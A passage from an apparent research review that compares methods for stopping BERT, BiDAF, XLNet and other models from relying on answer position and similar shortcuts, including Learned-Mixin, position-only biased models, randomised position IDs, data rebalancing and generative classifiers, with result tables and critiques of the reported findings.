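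| BERT, plain product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| BERT, Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| BiDAF, ordinary | 72.91 | 4.34 | 27.92 |
| BiDAF, plain product | 73.87 | 4.48 | 28.36 |
| BiDAF, Learned-Mixin | 66.79 | 60.77 | 62.84 |
| XLNet, ordinary | 87.24 | 16.77 | 45.27 |
| XLNet, plain product | 87.88 | 39.93 | 56.43 |
| XLNet, Learned-Mixin | 82.05 | 77.65 | 79.16 |

Learned-Mixin nearly excludes later tokens as candidate answers, much as cutting each training passage after its first sentence did, but it still lets the model read the rest of the passage. BERT's scores with the two methods are close, at 81.64 and 81.18.

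Taking the logarithm of the shares would have had a similar effect without a learned weight, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and even a plain product would then have excluded the later sentences completely. Learned-Mixin's advantage may therefore come from the scale of the bias rather than from adjusting the weight to each example. Training with g fixed at 7.42 would test this, but Ko and colleagues report no such run. They tried the entropy penalty, which made little difference because g was already large. A larger g always reduces the error in this training set, since every answer is in the first sentence.

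Scores on first-sentence answers fell by less than a point for BERT, but by about 6 points for BiDAF and 5 for XLNet. XLNet's exact-match rate on these answers fell further, from 79.0% to 68.8%, so it often seems to have found the right place but marked the wrong boundaries. All three models still scored lower than copies trained on a random sample of the same size, by 3.4 points for BERT, 7.7 for BiDAF and 9.2 for XLNet.

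Ko and colleagues also tried a word-level prior, based on how often answers start at each word position. It raised BERT's overall F1 by only about a point with either method. They attribute the small gain to the prior's softer distribution, but the missing logarithm may be partly responsible. In their illustrative example, the first word has a share of 0.30 and the tenth 0.001. Using these shares directly favours the first word over the tenth by a factor of 1.35, while using their logarithms would raise that factor to 300.

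### Other positions and ordinary data

Learned-Mixin also helped when the training answers were all in a later part of the passage. Each cell gives overall F1 without Learned-Mixin, then with it.

| Training answers in | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | 25.74 → 58.36 | 43.14 → 80.36 | 55.01 → 80.35 |
| Third | 19.04 → 53.80 | 52.89 → 77.91 | 54.56 → 79.99 |
| Fourth | 16.50 → 39.51 | 58.01 → 73.72 | 58.74 → 80.12 |
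| Fifth or later | 19.65 → 27.30 | 66.69 → 72.30 | 66.67 → 82.79 |

The explanation based on scale doesn't account for XLNet's result in the last row. A plain product raised XLNet's score to 81.85, almost as much as Learned-Mixin did, although the factor was below 2.7. It raised BERT's score by only one point, to 67.67. It is unclear why XLNet needed so much less correction.

On the other two data sets, BERT recovered less completely. When all training answers were in the first sentence, Learned-Mixin raised F1 from 27.99 to 44.50 on NewsQA and from 56.79 to 72.83 on NaturalQuestions. When all were in later sentences, it raised F1 from 56.15 to 58.22 on NewsQA and from 49.59 to 60.63 on NaturalQuestions. The NewsQA score of 44.50 is still 25 points below BERT's score with the full training set, although Ko and colleagues write that their methods prevented performance drops in all cases. Some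 of that gap must come from the smaller amount of training data.

The corrections made little difference when BERT was trained on all of SQuAD. Overall F1 was 88.63 with ordinary training, 88.87 with the plain product and 88.44 with Learned-Mixin, and scores inside and outside the first sentence stayed within 0.1 points of each other. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is safe when answer positions don't change much. The test is mild, though, because the shares for the first and third sentences are 0.32 and 0.18, so the plain product favours the first by a factor of only 1.15. The full-data results don't show how much a strong correction would lower F1 on ordinary data.

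Learned-Mixin adds one linear layer and has little effect on training time. The code in *position bias* requires a file of answer-position statistics for each training set, which is easy to produce once the developer knows that sentence position is the problem.

### A biased model that learns the cue

Shinoda and colleagues wanted a method that developers could use without knowing which relative positions the training set favours. They replaced each word of the passage with a 1 if it also occurs in the question and a 0 otherwise, and trained BERT to find answers from that sequence. They then froze this position-only model and used it as the biased model when training a second BERT on the full text. The developer has to suspect that the words shared by the passage and question matter, but doesn't need to know which side of them the answers are on.

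According to the same researchers' earlier Japanese paper, *抽出型質問応答における相対位置バイアスの除去* (2022), the position-only model also receives each word's absolute position. It could therefore also learn to prefer early answers, and some of the correction may be for absolute position.

They compared it with an answer prior, a fixed rule written separately for each filtered training set. The table gives the average change in F1 from adding Learned-Mixin to ordinary training. These are simple averages of the published scores for each value or range of d, the distance to the nearest overlap word.

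| Training answers | Position-only model, unseen positions | Position-only model, seen positions | Answer prior, unseen positions | Answer prior, seen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −1 | +7.4 | −1.6 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| \|d\| = 1 | +4.7 | −1.9 | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| d = 0 | +2.9 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| d ≥ 1 | +5.7 | −3.0 | +2.9 | +0.6 |

With the position-only model, F1 rose in 18 of 19 comparisons at unseen positions but fell in all nine at seen positions, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. The largest gain was 11.0 points, from 71.62 to 82.66, at d = 1 after training on d ≤ −1. This closed about half the gap to a model trained on all of SQuAD, which scored 92.49.

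Averaged over all four training sets, the method raised F1 by 4.9 points at unseen positions and lowered it by 2.1 points at seen ones. If those averages held in practice, the method would raise overall F1 only when more than about 30% of answers were in unseen positions.

### A prior that points the wrong way

The answer prior's weak results may be due to an error in its formulas rather than to the idea. When d ≤ −1, the overlap word comes before the answer, so a word just after an overlap word is a likely start for the answer. The formula printed for this training set instead gives equal probability to every word just *before* an overlap word. The formula for d ≥ 1 is reversed in the same way, and the Japanese paper prints the same two formulas.

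Judging by the scores, the experiments appear to have used the reversed formulas. With a plain product, the model trained on d ≤ −1 scored 25.23 at d = 1, compared with 71.62 after ordinary training. The model trained on d ≥ 1 scored 29.08 at d = −1, compared with 74.08. A reversed prior would lower the scores in this way because, during training, it would assign high probability to words on the wrong side of the overlap word, and the main model would have to learn to assign them very low probability. After the prior was removed, the main model would still assign these words very low probability, even when they were correct.

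Learned-Mixin can avoid this damage by lowering g, which may be why its scores with the same prior stayed close to those of ordinary training. When |d| = 1, the prior includes both neighbours of an overlap word, so reversing it makes no difference, and in that case the prior did better than the position-only model. This evidence is indirect, and confirming which formulas the experiments used requires checking the released code. Until someone does, the collapses are not good evidence against answer priors in general.

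### The full training set and 15 questions

Shinoda and colleagues also trained on all of SQuAD with the position-only model. With Learned-Mixin, the change in F1 ranged from +0.3 to −1.2 points, depending on d. The plain product lowered F1 at every d, by up to 5.1 points.

Learned-Mixin barely changed the gap between answers near an overlap word and answers further away. F1 went from 82.19 to 82.48 at d ≤ −3 and from 81.43 to 81.21 at d ≥ 3.

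The most impressive gain was Learned-Mixin's increase in F1 from 67.11 to 80.44 on questions that share no words with the passage. But the development set has only 15 such questions, so two more correct answers would add the same 13.33 points. Shinoda and colleagues call the conclusion unreliable.

### Randomising position IDs

Another approach makes position IDs less informative. For each training example, Ko and colleagues drew 384 different numbers between 1 and 512, sorted them and used them as BERT's position IDs. This kept the words in order but varied the gaps between their IDs.

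In models trained on first-sentence answers, replacing position IDs with sorted random numbers raised F1 on answers elsewhere from 12.12 to 34.63 and lowered it on first-sentence answers from 85.81 to 80.73. The gain was much smaller than Learned-Mixin's, probably because sorting preserves most of the position information. The 40th of the 384 sorted numbers averages about 53, with a standard deviation of only 4, and the standard deviation is below 7 even in the middle of the input. A model can therefore still use these IDs to detect whether a token is near the start.

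Ben Amor and colleagues shifted the position IDs of all the words in a training sentence by the same random amount, so a five-word sentence might get IDs 7 to 11 instead of 1 to 5. The start marker kept ID 0. This creates a gap before the first word, like the one in the study of system instructions, but its size varies, so the model can't learn to rely on it. In the method as printed, the smallest permitted shift depends on the sentence's length, and the model never trains on a sentence longer than one token at its ordinary position.

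Their second method joins the sentences of a training batch in random orders, with a separator between them, and leaves the position IDs unchanged. Each sentence then appears at many positions and among different neighbours. The table shows F1 for BERT on the repeated-sentence test.

| Training method | CoNLL03, sentence alone | CoNLL03, tenth copy | OntoNotes, sentence alone | OntoNotes, tenth copy |
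|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.66 | 88.35 | 83.89 | 81.76 |
| Random shift | 90.91 | 89.64 | 83.90 | 81.42 |
| Random joining | 90.88 | 90.00 | 83.82 | 81.46 |

On CoNLL03, BERT scored 2.31 points lower on the tenth copy of a sentence than on the sentence alone. Joining recovered 1.65 of those points, and shifting recovered 1.29. Neither method helped on OntoNotes. Accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed on either data set.

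Results across data sets suggest that these methods mainly give BERT practice with late positions. Joining helped most on TweeBank, which has almost no long sequences and few positional cues, raising F1 on the tenth copy from 74.4 to 78.1. It did not help on OntoNotes, which has the largest share of long sequences (7%). However, OntoNotes also has far more training data than the other data sets, which could equally explain the lack of improvement.

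Some of the results for individual classes suggest a learned shortcut instead. On CoNLL03, both methods improved tagging more for person names, which cluster at the start of sequences, than for miscellaneous names. But on OntoNotes, both methods lowered precision for person names, and only shifting improved recall. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest that their random changes had other, harmful effects on these classes.

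Joining also has an advantage in this test because its training inputs, like the test inputs, contain several sentences with separators between them. It requires more computation than shifting, which adds almost none. If a batch of 16 ten-word sentences becomes 16 inputs that each contain all the sentences, the model processes about 16 times as many words.

### Rebalancing the data

A developer can change a skewed training set instead of compensating for it. In the first-sentence experiment, shuffling the sentences of the training passages beat Learned-Mixin by 0.3 points of overall F1 for BERT, 2.4 for BiDAF and 7.0 for XLNet.

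Ko and colleagues nevertheless advise against shuffling sentences, because it breaks the links between them. The damage hardly shows on SQuAD, but it could be much greater on a task where evidence is spread over several sentences.

Selecting a balanced set leaves the text intact but requires examples in every position. Ko's first-sentence set cannot be balanced this way because it has no examples outside the first sentence. Where such examples exist, they may be few. Ding and Kejriwal discarded 63% of their instances to flatten the distribution of emotion causes across positions. Balanced retriever training, by contrast, could draw on hundreds of thousands of generated queries.

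Weighting examples wastes less data than discarding them. Suppose 80 of 100 documents have the cause just before the emotion and 20 have it elsewhere. Discarding 60 of the first group balances the two groups but leaves only 40 documents. Giving each of the 20 a weight of 4 also balances them, and for estimating an average, the weighted set is equivalent to about (Σw)² / Σw² = 160² / 400 = 64 equally weighted documents. However, those 20 documents carry half of the total weight, so any labelling errors or oddities in them matter more.

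Position may be one of the easier shortcuts to correct with data, since BERT needed fewer counterexamples for it than for the other shortcuts Shinoda and colleagues compared. An ensemble is more useful when new examples are unavailable or when moving the text would destroy the evidence.

### Generative classifiers

Another option is to change the type of model. Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to rely less on position, but later results with FlanT5 cast some doubt on this.

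Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested the broader belief that generative classifiers resist shortcuts. They compared three kinds:

- A *discriminative* classifier such as BERT estimates the probability of each label given the text, P(y | x).
- A *pure generative* classifier learns P(x | y). It puts each possible label before the text in turn and chooses the one that makes the whole text most probable.
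- A *pseudo-generative* classifier also learns to predict the words of the text, but the label comes after the text and the model predicts it in a single pass.

The best-controlled comparison used small networks and artificial data. One feature reflected the label, a second reflected a shortcut attribute that matched the label in 90% of examples, and the rest were noise. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and the generative one had 18,440, and both were trained the same way. The generative network did worse than the discriminative one when the shortcut failed, and its accuracy fell almost to chance as the number of noise features grew. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues explain that a generative model, which models P(x | y), has to account for everything in the input, including shortcuts and noise, whereas a discriminative model can ignore features that don't help predict the label.

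In one test, a language model rewrote positive film reviews in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English, with up to 90% of the training reviews following this pattern. In the test data, style was random. When 90% of the training reviews followed the pattern, worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and style, was about 27% for BERT and near zero for the purely generative GPT-2. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the same test if the four groups were about equal in size, because a model that failed completely on one group could score at most 75%.

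They also used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy for models of three sizes trained from scratch and for the standard pretrained versions.

| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
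| GPT-2, pure generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-type, pseudo-generative | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

Pure generative classifiers did worse than BERT at every size. The pseudo-generative ones beat BERT in five of eight comparisons, but the text experiments used only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

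None of these experiments varied position, and their models predicted labels. The models Ko and colleagues had in mind write out an answer after reading the text, which makes them more like pseudo-generative classifiers than purely generative ones. The study therefore undermines the general claim that generative models avoid shortcuts, but it doesn't show whether writing out an answer reduces reliance on position. Training an answer-writing model and a span-selecting model of similar size on Ko's first-sentence set would test that directly.

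### Gains and costs compared

The gains below come from different tests and are not directly comparable. Scores are F1 for BERT unless the row lists another model or measure.

| Method | Knowledge required | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product with sentence prior (Ko and colleagues) | Share of training answers in each sentence | Answers outside the first sentence: 12.1 → 18.7 | None measured for first-sentence answers |
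| Learned-Mixin with sentence prior (Ko and colleagues) | Same | Answers outside the first sentence: 12.1 → 79.8 | First-sentence answers: −0.7 (BiDAF −6.1, XLNet −5.2) |
| Learned-Mixin with position-only model (Shinoda and colleagues) | That overlap words may be a cue, but not where answers cluster | Unseen positions: +4.9 on average | Seen positions: −2.1 on average; a second model to train |
| Random, sorted position IDs (Ko and colleagues) | That absolute position may be a cue | Answers outside the first sentence: 12.1 → 34.6 | First-sentence answers: −5.1 |
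| Random shift (Ben Amor and colleagues) | None about the labels | Tenth copy: +1.3 on CoNLL03, none on OntoNotes | Almost none |
| Random joining (Ben Amor and colleagues) | None about the labels | Tenth copy: +1.7 on CoNLL03, none on OntoNotes | Much longer training inputs |
| Shuffling training sentences (Ko and colleagues) | That single sentences contain the answers | All answers: 37.5 → 81.9 | Breaks links between sentences |
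| Balanced selection (Yu and colleagues, for retrievers) | Position of the evidence in every example | Sensitivity index 56–87% below that of the most skewed models | Needs examples in every position; lower scores where evidence usually comes early |
| Pseudo-generative classifier (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues) | None | Position not tested; mixed results on other shortcuts | Very low worst-group accuracy in the smallest models |
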